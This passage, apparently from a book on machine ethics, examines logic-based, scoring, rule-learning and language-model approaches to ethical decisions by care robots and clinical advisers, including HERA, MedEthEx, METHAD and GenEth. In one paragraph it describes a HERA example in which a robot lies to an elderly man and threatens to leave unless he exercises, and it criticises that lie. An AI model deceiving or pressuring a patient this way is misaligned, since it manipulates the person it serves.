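The theorem is close to trivial, because the example defines the best outcome as the one in which neither bad act occurs, and O* forbids both. Proofs become useful when a code has thousands of rules and nobody can see at a glance what follows from them. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a realistic system to need no more than about four million formulas, and they thought provers could already handle that many fast enough. Hyper took long enough on about a dozen formulas to make this look optimistic, though some of that time was probably start-up time.

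Even a flawless proof shows only what follows from a given code. If the hospital's managers had chosen J*, the same software would have certified that R2 must withhold the drug. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their obligations, so it doesn't cover a jammed drawer or a failed motor.

It also does not cover mistakes about the facts. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a reply to this line of work, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would go wrong if the robot's perception gave it false information. In the hospital example, "delay" is a symbol that is either true or false. Somebody has to decide whether a tablet that arrives twenty minutes late counts as delayed, or whether a robot that makes the woman with the hip operation wait until six is delaying her codeine or following the prescription. Most of the moral difficulty in her case lies in that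 classification, which the prover takes as an input.

Bringsjord and colleagues themselves raise the problem of clashing duties, using a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Their version concerns a surgeon, but it works just as well with a tablet:

1. A nurse ought to give a patient a tablet at eight: Ought(give).
2. It ought to be that if she gives it, she signs the chart: Ought(if give, then sign).
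3. If she doesn't give it, she ought not to sign: if not give, then Ought(not sign).
4. She doesn't give it.

This happens on real wards and involves no contradiction. Yet standard deontic logic derives Ought(sign) from the first two statements and Ought(not sign) from the other two, and its axiom forbids both from holding at once. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover working from these four statements could derive that any action is permissible, including withholding every drug on the ward.

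Careful wording removes this contradiction. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, worked through a similar example about a thief and used Hyper to detect the inconsistent version. They prefer to write conditional duties in the form "if give, then Ought(sign)", so that the duty to sign arises only if the nurse actually gives the tablet. But rewording can't help when two duties really conflict, as they do for Scheutz's robot. Standard deontic logic can only treat this conflict as an error in the code. A person has to decide which duty gives way and write that into the code in advance.

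Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, use another hospital robot to argue against a scoring system. The robot has enough battery to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to reach its charging station afterwards. If several more emergencies are likely later, leaving to recharge can have the higher expected utility. They think that the robot should stay, and that people who saw it leave would stop trusting it. Like Dworkin, they therefore want some actions ruled out whatever their score. That seems right as a point about trust, but the rule may lead to more deaths later in the night, and a defender of J could make much the same complaint about O*.

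### A painkiller with a harmful side effect

The HERA project (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") also scores consequences, but judges the same action under several principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library in which a designer lists the available actions, what each one causes, how good or bad each consequence is, and what the robot intends. The software then checks whether each action is permissible under each principle.

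The utilitarian principle permits only the option with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it.

Suppose a robot can give morphine or do nothing. The figures here are invented, but the method is HERA's. Morphine relieves the pain, worth +5, and slows the patient's breathing somewhat, worth −2. Without it the pain continues, at −5, and the breathing stays normal, at +2. Giving the drug scores 5 − 2 = 3 and doing nothing scores −5 + 2 = −3, so the utilitarian principle requires the morphine. The Pareto principle permits both options, since each is better in one respect. Double effect imposes five conditions:

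1. The act itself must be good or neutral. Handing over a drug is neutral.
2. The robot must not intend the harm. It intends only the relief.
3. It must intend something good, which it does.
4. The harm must not be a means to the good. HERA tests this by setting the harm to "false" in the model and leaving the rest alone. If the breathing stayed normal, the morphine would still relieve the pain, so the slowed breathing is a side effect.
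5. The good must outweigh the harm, and 5 − 2 is more than zero.

Double effect therefore permits the morphine. It would forbid a sedative that relieves the patient's distress only by making them unconscious, even if unconsciousness were given the same −2 and all the totals stayed the same. If the software sets unconsciousness to "false", the relief disappears too, which shows that the harm is the means to the relief.

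The principles diverge again if the cupboard also holds a milder painkiller that works just as well for this pain and has no side effect:

| Proposed action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine, when the alternative is nothing | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Sedative, when the alternative is nothing | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Morphine, when a harmless equivalent is available | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

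The last row shows a defect in HERA's version of double effect. Its fifth condition compares the good and bad effects of the morphine with each other but does not compare the morphine with the alternatives. Some versions of the doctrine avoid this by also requiring the agent to minimize the harm.

The verdict on the sedative is also doubtful. Anaesthetists make patients unconscious to spare them pain, and hardly anybody thinks that wrong. A designer could get the accepted answer by giving unconsciousness a value of zero, but then the designer's choice of value, rather than double effect, would decide the case. Double effect is more convincing about lying. In one of HERA's examples, a robot tells an elderly man, Mr. Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie scores well because it makes him healthier. Double effect forbids it because his false belief is the means to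 that benefit, which is a more precise objection to the kind of blackmail that Wilson rejected for SAM.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, would instead match the principle to the setting, using the Pareto principle for most civilian robots and less strict principles for disasters and war. The Pareto principle works badly for medicines because almost every drug has some side effect. When the only alternative is no treatment, it therefore permits both giving the drug and withholding it, however severe the pain.

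HERA can also revise its values. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that this patient regards being sedated as a harm. In HERA's example model, people complain about bad things with probability 0.8 and about other things with probability 0.2. One complaint about being sedated raises the robot's probability that sedation is a harm to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. The probability that double effect permits the sedative falls to 0.2 and then to 0.06. This is a sensible way to learn how much grogginess a patient will accept, but it only works if the patient is alert enough to complain.

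The causal models are cruder. Designers build them by hand, and in them a drug either slows breathing or doesn't, so designers would have to include a 1 in 500 risk in the score themselves. The harm from opioids also builds up over many doses, whereas HERA judges one act at a time. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended the approach to whole plans. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), by Bringsjord's group, automates the doctrine using the group's own logic.

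### Checking care robots in 2026

Recent work focuses more on finding mistakes in a robot's rules than on choosing which moral theory to install. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies checking tools to ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users write each rule as a default followed by a series of "unless" clauses. Software then translates the rules into logic and searches for faults.

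One of ALMI's rules was to call emergency support if the user was lying on the floor. If the user did not agree to the call, the robot must not call for several minutes. Another rule was to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The tools showed that the robot couldn't obey both rules if the alarm went off soon after someone on the floor had refused help. They also showed that the robot would never call for an unconscious person, who can't agree to the call. A further check on a model of a candidate design showed that the robot would finish fetching ingredients for dinner before it dealt with a fall, and so would miss its deadline.

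These discoveries are useful, and a design team might miss them, but choosing how to fix the rules is still a moral decision. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the smoke-alarm conflict by cutting the ban on calling to one minute. After that minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from overriding a conscious person who has said no. A competent patient might reasonably want a refusal to last longer, and the rules could have kept the longer ban with an exception for fire.

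De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, enforce similar rules while the robot is running. Their humanoid helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. A separate program monitors the robot and corrects its behaviour when it breaks any of nine rules. In tests in simulation and on a real robot, this added negligible delay. If a patient stops exercising, for example, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, but it offers encouragement if the patient has done too few repetitions, and suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercise has caused a physical problem.

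Neither robot hands out medicines, but the format would suit an as-needed prescription. A rule might read, "When the patient asks for a painkiller, give it, unless the last dose was less than six hours ago, in which case explain when the next dose is due, unless the pain is new, in which case alert the nurse." In the system that De Sanctis and colleagues use, the last clause whose condition holds takes priority. If a woman asked two hours early because of a new pain in her chest, the robot would therefore alert the nurse. With the two "unless" clauses in the opposite order, it would tell her to wait for her next dose. Both versions are logically consistent, so a consistency check would pass either one. One of the tools that Calinescu and colleagues describe could catch the dangerous order, but only if somebody had listed an unreported new pain among the things that must never happen.

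## A patient refuses treatment: a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts

In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules and software applied or checked them. MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors and nurses, instead finds a rule that fits ethicists' verdicts on a few cases. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) hoped the program would be a first step towards machines that are sensitive to ethical issues when they deal with people who need care.

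The program handles a single dilemma. A health care worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, and the patient has refused it. The worker must choose whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind; forcing the treatment is not an option. The refusal may come from a mistake, a passing fear or depression, and a worker who accepts it too quickly may leave the patient with a choice they will regret. But a worker who keeps arguing treats the patient's settled decision about their own body as if it were still open.

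The same team had already built a simpler program called Jeremy, which carried out the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user rates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, but they rejected it because it can justify killing one person to save five. The theory also handles refusals badly, because the benefit of an antibiotic that will very probably save a life would outweigh almost any objection the patient had to taking it.

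### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx scores both actions, accepting the refusal and trying again, on three of the four principles of medical ethics, leaving out justice. For nonmaleficence, an action gets +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm and +1 if it will probably prevent some harm. It gets −1 if it will probably lead to some harm that the worker could have prevented, −2 if that harm is severe, and 0 if harm isn't at stake. Beneficence is scored on the same five values, but for improvements in the patient's quality of life.

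Autonomy has three values here. Trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal meets all three conditions of full autonomy. Accepting a refusal that doesn't meet all three, for instance because the patient has a false belief, scores +1. Such a refusal is called "impaired" below, although the patient is still competent.

The treatment would have prevented no harm, some harm or severe harm. It would have improved the patient's life not at all, somewhat or significantly. The refusal is either fully autonomous or impaired. These scales allow 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Each case fixes all six scores, because if the worker accepts the refusal, the patient stands to lose whatever they stood to gain from another attempt.

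Unlike Jeremy, MedEthEx has no separate entry for probability. Its definitions mention only what is likely, so the user has to decide whether a 1 in 500 chance of a dangerous reaction counts as severe harm, some harm or none.

### Four verdicts

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, a man has an infection that will probably kill him if untreated. He refuses a drug that would almost certainly cure it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it.

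In the virus case, a man refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms of an infection that will run its course anyway. He has heard false rumours that the drug is unsafe. His refusal is impaired, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.

In the chemotherapy case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him to accept treatment.

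The last patient has a large, noncancerous growth on his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and simple, safe surgery would remove it. He refuses because he has resigned himself to being an outcast, which his doctor attributes to depression. The doctor should try again here too, because the operation could greatly improve his life.

The table gives the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's, so a positive number means that the duty favours the right action.

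| Case | Right action | Trying again | Accepting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | accept | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | −4, −4, 3 |
| Virus | accept | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy | try again | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, −2 |
| Facial growth | try again | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | 0, 4, −2 |

Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted scores can't capture how the duties relate, and their own cases support this. Let a be the weight of one point of autonomy, and let h be the combined weight of one point of nonmaleficence and one of beneficence. The sum gives the right answer in the antibiotic case only if 3a is greater than 4h, so h must be less than three-quarters of a. It gives the right answer in the chemotherapy case only if 2h is greater than 2a, so h must be greater than a. No positive weights can meet both conditions,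 because a fully autonomous refusal scores just one point more than an impaired one, yet it has to override everything else.

### From verdicts to a rule

Anderson and colleagues instead used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules rather than numerical weights. The program receives true and false examples and searches for a rule that covers all the true ones and none of the false ones. Here the rule defines a relation called "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another. The four verdicts are the true examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs of the differences and gives four false examples.

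Let N, B and A be the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, always the first action's score minus the second's. MedEthEx learned that the first action supersedes the second if at least one of these clauses holds:

1. N ≥ −4 and B ≥ −4 and A ≥ 3
2. N ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. N ≥ 1 and B ≥ −4 and A ≥ −2
4. N ≥ −4 and B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

A bound of −4 has no effect, because no difference can be lower than that. Clause 1 therefore depends only on autonomy. Clause 3 requires some advantage in preventing harm, regardless of benefit, while clause 4 requires a large advantage in benefit, regardless of harm.

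The learner sets the bounds to exclude the false examples. It built clause 3 to cover the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2). If all three bounds were −4, the clause would cover that case but also every false example: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). Raising the bound on N to 1 excludes all of them except (4, 4, −3). Covering that example would have the doctor keep arguing with the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds, so the learner also raises the bound on A to −2, which excludes it. The training cases don't require a higher bound on B, so it stays at −4.

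Under these clauses, the worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals among the 18 cases. Of the nine impaired refusals, the worker should challenge seven and accept the two in which no harm and little or no benefit are at stake. In plain terms, a health care worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, believe that nobody had stated this principle before, though ethicists' judgements implied it. They also note that it fits Ross's view that harming people, or letting harm come to them, is worse than failing to help them.

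They report that four verdicts were enough to get the other 14 cases right. But 12 of the 14 follow from common sense, so this is less impressive than it sounds. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one that will only make him uncomfortable. If the doctor should challenge an impaired refusal when some harm and some benefit are at stake, the doctor should also challenge one when more of either is at stake. The program had to go beyond such reasoning only for impaired refusals of treatments that prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life, such as a blood thinner that prevents strokes but doesn't make anyone feel better. For these, MedEthEx recommends trying again, which seems right.

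The method is useful mainly because it produces a principle short enough for people to argue about. It saves little work, since a committee could have filled in the 18 boxes by hand in an afternoon.

### Moving between cases and principles

Anderson and colleagues based their procedure on the American philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles. They collect cases on which ethicists agree, let the program abstract a principle from them, and test the principle on further cases. If an ethicist finds a case that the principle gets wrong, that case becomes another training example and the program adjusts the principle's clauses.

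As philosophers usually understand reflective equilibrium, someone who finds a principle convincing may also decide that their verdict on a case was mistaken. MedEthEx cannot make this kind of adjustment because it treats the verdicts as fixed. The ethicists could still change a verdict themselves after reading the principle, and they might reconsider the virus case. Under the principle, the doctor should accept as final a refusal that depends on a false rumour. But the doctor could explain in half a minute that the rumour is untrue, and arguably owes the patient that information however little the drug would help him.

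The program can't recommend correcting a patient's mistake and then accepting whatever the patient decides, because this is neither of its two actions. If this counts as trying again, the ethicists would have to reverse their verdict on the virus case. The rule would then have to recommend trying again whenever an impaired refusal deprived the patient of any benefit. With only four training cases, a single doubtful verdict can change the rule considerably.

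### A refused painkiller

Suppose the woman recovering from a hip operation now refuses her codeine because a neighbour has told her, wrongly, that the manufacturer has recalled the tablets. Without them she will be in moderate pain and sleep badly. Trying again would prevent some harm and improve her life somewhat, so it scores (1, 1, −1). Accepting her impaired refusal scores (−1, −1, 1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives (2, 2, −2) for trying again.

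Clause 3 applies because N is at least 1 and A is not below −2, so under the rule the nurse should try again. No clause covers the differences for accepting, (−2, −2, 2), so the recommendation is clear.

However, it depends on counting untreated pain as a harm. In the virus case, the ethicists scored relief from symptoms only as a benefit and gave nonmaleficence a zero. If the nurse scores the codeine the same way, the differences for trying again become (0, 2, −2). No clause covers those values, and clause 2 recommends accepting. The advice reverses because the nurse has scored pain relief differently, although the woman's pain and the rumour are the same.

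The scales are also coarse. When pain is scored as a harm, the woman has the same profile as the man who denies having cancer, although he stands to lose months of life and she stands to lose a night's sleep. The answer happens to be the same for both. Anderson and Anderson say that if ethicists ever gave different verdicts on two cases with the same profile, the system would need another duty or a finer scale.

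A more serious gap is side effects, a common reason for refusing a medicine. In all 18 cases, trying again scores zero or better on nonmaleficence, so the treatment itself never counts as harmful. If the woman refused codeine because it makes her sick and confused, the program would have no place to record that, except perhaps as a lower benefit. The chemotherapy case avoids the problem by specifying that the extra months would be relatively free of pain.

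### A request for a risky extra dose

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. For a care robot, requests for medication are an obvious case to test. The extension that follows, including its scores, is not theirs.

A patient in severe pain asks for an extra dose of morphine. The dose would greatly relieve his pain but would probably slow his breathing dangerously. Earlier doses have left him confused, so his request is impaired. If the relief counts as a benefit and the breathing problem as a harm, giving the dose scores (−2, 2, 1) and withholding it scores (2, −2, −1). Subtracting the second score from the first gives (−4, 4, 2).

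Clause 4 requires a large benefit, which giving the dose provides, so giving it supersedes withholding it. For withholding, the differences are (4, −4, −2). Clause 3 requires an advantage in preventing harm, which withholding the dose provides, so withholding it also supersedes giving it. The rule contradicts itself, so a robot that relied on it would need another way to choose.

This never happens with refusals, because the recommended treatment prevents harm, brings a benefit or does both, so each of those two duties either favours trying again or is unaffected. Clause 3 could therefore safely ignore benefit, and clause 4 could safely ignore harm. But a risky painkiller brings both benefit and harm, and the two clauses then support opposite actions. Anderson and colleagues see an advantage of logical clauses in that software can check them for consistency across all cases. The clauses are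 consistent for the 18 refusals, but five-point scales for three duties allow 729 combinations of differences, and in 151 of them the clauses rank each action above the other.

If the patient is clear-headed and fully informed, there is no contradiction, but the answer is worse. The difference in autonomy rises to 3, so clause 1 applies and the robot should hand over the morphine even if it will probably kill him. Under the same clause, the prison's carers would have had to give JJ his boiled sweets. The program learned from refusals, where a fully autonomous decision does settle the matter, and its scores don't distinguish refusing something from asking for it.

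An ethicist could begin to repair the rule by adding the verdict that the robot should withhold the dangerous dose from the muddled patient. To fit that verdict, the learner would raise clause 4's bound on N from −4 to −3, which would remove the contradiction in this case. The contradiction would remain for a dose that carries only some harm and brings the same great relief, where giving minus withholding is (−2, 4, 2). That case needs another verdict, but it is much less obvious what ethicists would say, and they might well disagree.

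### Relying on agreement among ethicists

The program can learn only where there is an agreed answer. Anderson and colleagues took their verdicts from the ethicist on their team and from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who discussed similar cases in a 1989 book on making decisions for others. They believed that these verdicts reflected a consensus among bioethicists, but did not report a survey to confirm it. They are surely right about fully autonomous refusals, since the law in many countries also upholds them. A survey might have been useful to check for consensus on the virus case.

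Anderson and Anderson reply that people exaggerate the disagreement among ethicists. They say ethicists now agree about slavery and much of medical practice, though disputes such as abortion get the attention. They add that scoring cases duty by duty may resolve a disagreement or at least show exactly what it is about. Where disagreement persists, they think machines probably should not act, even if that means doing without some useful ones. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014), which describes a more general successor to MedEthEx, repeats this last point without the "probably".

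This is a sensible condition for an adviser. Anderson and colleagues began with advisers partly because an adviser can pass a hard decision back to its user. The user can also supply the judgements the program needs, such as whether a refusal is fully autonomous. A robot alone with a patient would have to make those judgements itself, and it can't always decline to act. If ethicists disagree about whether it should give the extra dose and it therefore does nothing, it has withheld the dose, as one side recommended. The robot can call a supervisor, but it needs a default action in case nobody answers.

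The condition might still work if it required consensus about defaults rather than about the right answer. Ethicists who disagree about the dose may agree about what a robot should do while the matter is in dispute, for example that it should withhold anything that could stop a patient's breathing and keep calling for help.

Agreement can also be mistaken or out of date. Anderson and colleagues mention medicine's fairly recent shift from paternalism to a more active role for patients. A program trained on doctors' verdicts from before that shift would probably have learned to challenge refusals much more often, while matching their consensus just as closely. Anderson and Anderson accept that any such system must allow for updates.

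### METHAD: more cases and softer rules

In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe an adviser, developed in Munich, that is meant to cover many kinds of clinical dilemma instead of one. The user enters about 20 facts about the case, including how much the treatment would change the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, how likely that is, what risks it carries and how willing the patient is to take them. The adviser can therefore account for probabilities and side effects, which MedEthEx leaves out. It also covers children and adults who lack capacity, and can take account of a living will or a relative who knows what the patient wanted. Like MedEthEx, it omits the principle of justice.

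METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts connected by weighted links. The autonomy node, for example, receives input from the patient's capacity to decide and from whether the patient is an adult. At each step, the program multiplies each value coming into a node by the weight on its link, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. It repeats this for all the nodes until the values settle. An output node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

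The team used a genetic algorithm to find the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and mutates them over many generations. The team trained the program on 69 cases from published collections, many of them ethics casebooks. Where a source gave no solution, the team's own ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that even real committees' decisions are not objectively correct.

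The team repeatedly trained the network on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as a yes, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the new ones. The average gap between its output and the ethicists' answer was 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on the new ones. The drop in accuracy suggests that it had partly fitted the peculiarities of its examples, as expected with so few. METHAD may help medical students practise their reasoning, which is one of the uses Meier and colleagues suggest, but a program that gets one new case in four wrong is nowhere near good enough to control a robot.

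METHAD's most revealing errors were on MedEthEx's own dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses highly beneficial treatment. In such cases, such as a Jehovah's Witness declining a blood transfusion, its output in favour of treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. An error of 0.6 is enough to turn a clear no into a yes. Many training cases had paired a large medical benefit and few side effects with treatment, and the network had not learned that a refusal can override both. A network that adds up considerations can't easily represent a veto of this kind. This looks like a milder form of the problem with weights in MedEthEx's training cases.

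The team reduced the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive. In the example now on the project's website, the recommendation to treat first rises because treatment would save the patient's life, then falls once the network processes the patient's competent refusal. More examples make such an error less likely but don't rule it out. A designer who wanted a guarantee could put a fixed rule in front of the network so that it never scores forced treatment of a competent patient.

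METHAD handles requests for treatment better than MedEthEx does. In another of the website's examples, a patient with limited capacity asks for a treatment that is unlikely to prolong her life and would probably make it worse. METHAD starts from her wishes but ends by recommending against the treatment. Because it produces one number, it can't recommend two opposite actions at once, as MedEthEx's clauses do, and a result near 0.5 shows the user that the case is close. The drawback is that METHAD has no written principle for people to read. They can inspect the weights on its 54 links, but a doctor would find those much harder to argue with than MedEthEx's single sentence.

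### Language models as ethics advisers

Since 2025, researchers have mostly turned to language models, which need no scores or specially collected training cases. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tested three models from 2024 on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, seven of them about refusing treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain. His wife has called an ambulance, but he refuses all help. He is distressed but knows who and where he is. The models had to answer whether the crew should take him to hospital. MedEthEx's answer would depend on whether pain had impaired his refusal, and its strongest advice would be to keep talking to him.

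The models at first matched the majority view of five physicians in 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, not much better than a coin toss. The researchers then reworked the instructions, for instance by restating the question and having the model reason in steps, until agreement stopped improving, at 38 to 40 cases. But they measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to tune the instructions. The result is therefore comparable to METHAD's 92 per cent on its training cases, and agreement on new cases could be considerably lower.

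Newer models also differ from one another. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues put 60 short dilemmas to five models, four of them from 2025. On average, two models gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. The smallest model endorsed the proposed action in 17 per cent of its answers, and the others in 39 to 44 per cent. The study had no reference answers, so it measures agreement, not correctness. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, which leaves little room for the details that decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also found substantial differences in how leading models rank autonomy, benefit, harm and justice when they make clinical recommendations.

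The results from Mugu and colleagues count against using such differences to apply the Andersons' condition automatically, by letting a robot act only when several models agree. Before the researchers changed the instructions, the three models agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did among themselves (0.73 compared with 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet none of them scored above 0.32 against the physicians' majority view. Models can evidently share a mistake, perhaps because they learn from much the same text.

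Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, return to reflective equilibrium in a different form. Their system works through a dilemma in 20 steps, from a first intuitive judgement to a revised one. Several language models look for relevant principles, produce counterarguments and score the considerations on each side. Unlike MedEthEx, the system can revise a verdict in light of a principle. Kim and Ahn ran four versions of it 500 times each and found that dividing the work among several models raised the scores for justification and for fit with ethical norms. But language models also assigned those scores, so the results show only how language models rate each design. Kim and Ahn say the experiment doesn't establish whether the advice is right, which would take a comparison with human judgement like the one Mugu and colleagues made.

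## A reminder robot that decides when to report a missed dose

The Andersons next took the principle that MedEthEx had learned and used it to control Nao, the humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. They write in Scientific American that, to their knowledge, Nao is the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

When a patient answers a reminder with "no" or "later", Nao can do nothing more, remind the patient again later, or report the missed dose. It never withholds a drug or forces one on anyone, so its choices are less serious than the decision about extra morphine. But the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult who is entitled to refuse, and they count both reminding too often and reporting too soon as violations of autonomy.

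### From a physician's estimates to a reminder

Before the robot starts, the supervising physician enters five things:

- the time at which the patient should take the medicine
- the greatest harm that could result from not taking it (for example none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours before the harm becomes that bad
- the greatest benefit the physician expects from the medicine
- the number of hours before the patient loses that benefit

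Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that the software uses these entries to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and updates those levels over time. When the dose first falls due, a ten-minute delay usually makes little difference, so respect for autonomy favours leaving the patient alone. The harm or loss of benefit then grows until reminding ranks above not reminding under the principle, and the robot reminds the patient again. It contacts the supervisor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

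The physician's entries determine when the robot reports a missed dose, and whether it does so, as an invented example shows. A patient should take a heart tablet at eight in the morning, and the physician enters that missing it causes considerable harm after 12 hours. Suppose considerable harm counts as 2 and some harm as 1. The harm grows steadily, and the robot reports a missed dose when it reaches 1. The robot then e-mails the physician at two in the afternoon. If the physician had entered "some" harm after 12 hours, the robot would have waited until eight in the evening. If the physician had entered no harm and only some benefit, it would never have reported the missed dose.

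### The rule for reporting

GenEth, the more general successor to MedEthEx, builds its set of duties from cases an ethicist gives it. It adds a duty or widens a scale when the verdicts would otherwise contradict each other. As a first test, Anderson and Anderson had it relearn the reminder robot's rule from scratch.

In the first case, the patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. The ethicist judges that the robot should notify the supervisor, and GenEth infers a duty to minimize harm. In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the robot should not notify. GenEth first proposes a duty to minimize benefit, because the action the ethicist chose benefits the patient less. The ethicist rejects this duty. No other duty favours not notifying, so the program prompts for a missing consideration, and the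 ethicist enters respect for the patient's autonomy.

In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist decides that the robot should report the missed dose. Because the scale has only one degree of benefit, this case has the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by adding a second degree of benefit.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print the resulting rule. Harm and autonomy have scores from −1 to 1, and benefit from −2 to 2. As in MedEthEx's rule, the clauses compare two actions by the differences in their scores, here H for preventing harm, B for providing benefit and A for respecting autonomy, and one satisfied clause is enough:

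1. H ≥ 1
2. B ≥ 3
3. H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1

Under clause 1, any advantage in preventing harm is enough to support an action, regardless of the other duties. Clause 2 requires a large advantage in benefit, which in these cases means the patient would otherwise lose a considerable benefit. Clause 3 protects the patient's wish to be left alone. Notifying scores −1 for autonomy and not notifying scores 1, so A is −2 for notifying, and the clause can never support notifying. A is 2 for not notifying, which the clause supports unless the patient would come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

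When a missed dose risks harm, notifying scores (1, 0, −1) and not notifying scores (−1, 0, 1) on harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. Notifying minus not notifying gives (2, 0, −2), which satisfies clause 1, so the robot should notify. The reverse difference, (−2, 0, 2), satisfies no clause.

If the patient misses a mild painkiller, notifying scores (0, 1, −1) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1), a difference of (0, 2, −2). Clause 1 fails because no harm is at stake, clause 2 because the benefit is too small, and clause 3 because the loss of autonomy is too large. For not notifying, the differences are (0, −2, 2), which satisfy clause 3, so the robot should not notify anyone. The woman recovering from her hip operation could therefore skip her codeine without being reported, as long as her doctor had entered her pain as a lost benefit rather than a harm.

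The rule doesn't give a fully autonomous refusal the extra point that MedEthEx did. Anderson and Anderson say that the reminder dilemma doesn't need such a wide scale for autonomy. A man with a lifelong religious objection to a drug therefore gets the same autonomy score as a man who doesn't feel like getting up, and the robot reports them both if harm is possible. That is defensible, because a report doesn't override a refusal and the nurse who receives it may well accept the patient's decision. But the nurse still has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind, which is the decision MedEthEx was built to help with.

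In GenEth's fourth case, the medicine again offers only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all, and the verdict is to notify. This contradicts the second case, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximize interaction. Under the new rule, silence is enough reason to notify someone. That seems prudent, since a silent patient may have had a stroke, though many will be asleep or not wearing their hearing aids.

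### ETHEL and the resident who says "later"

To illustrate how a fuller version would behave, the Andersons tell a story about ETHEL (Ethical Eldercare Robot), an imagined robot that helps staff at an assisted living facility. It charges its batteries, visits residents, runs errands and gives reminders. Whenever circumstances change, it ranks its possible actions again and does the one ranked highest.

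ETHEL tells a resident that it is time for a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. Only a little benefit is at stake, so the robot puts respect for his autonomy first and accepts the delay. It then continues its rounds and fetches a book that another resident can't reach.

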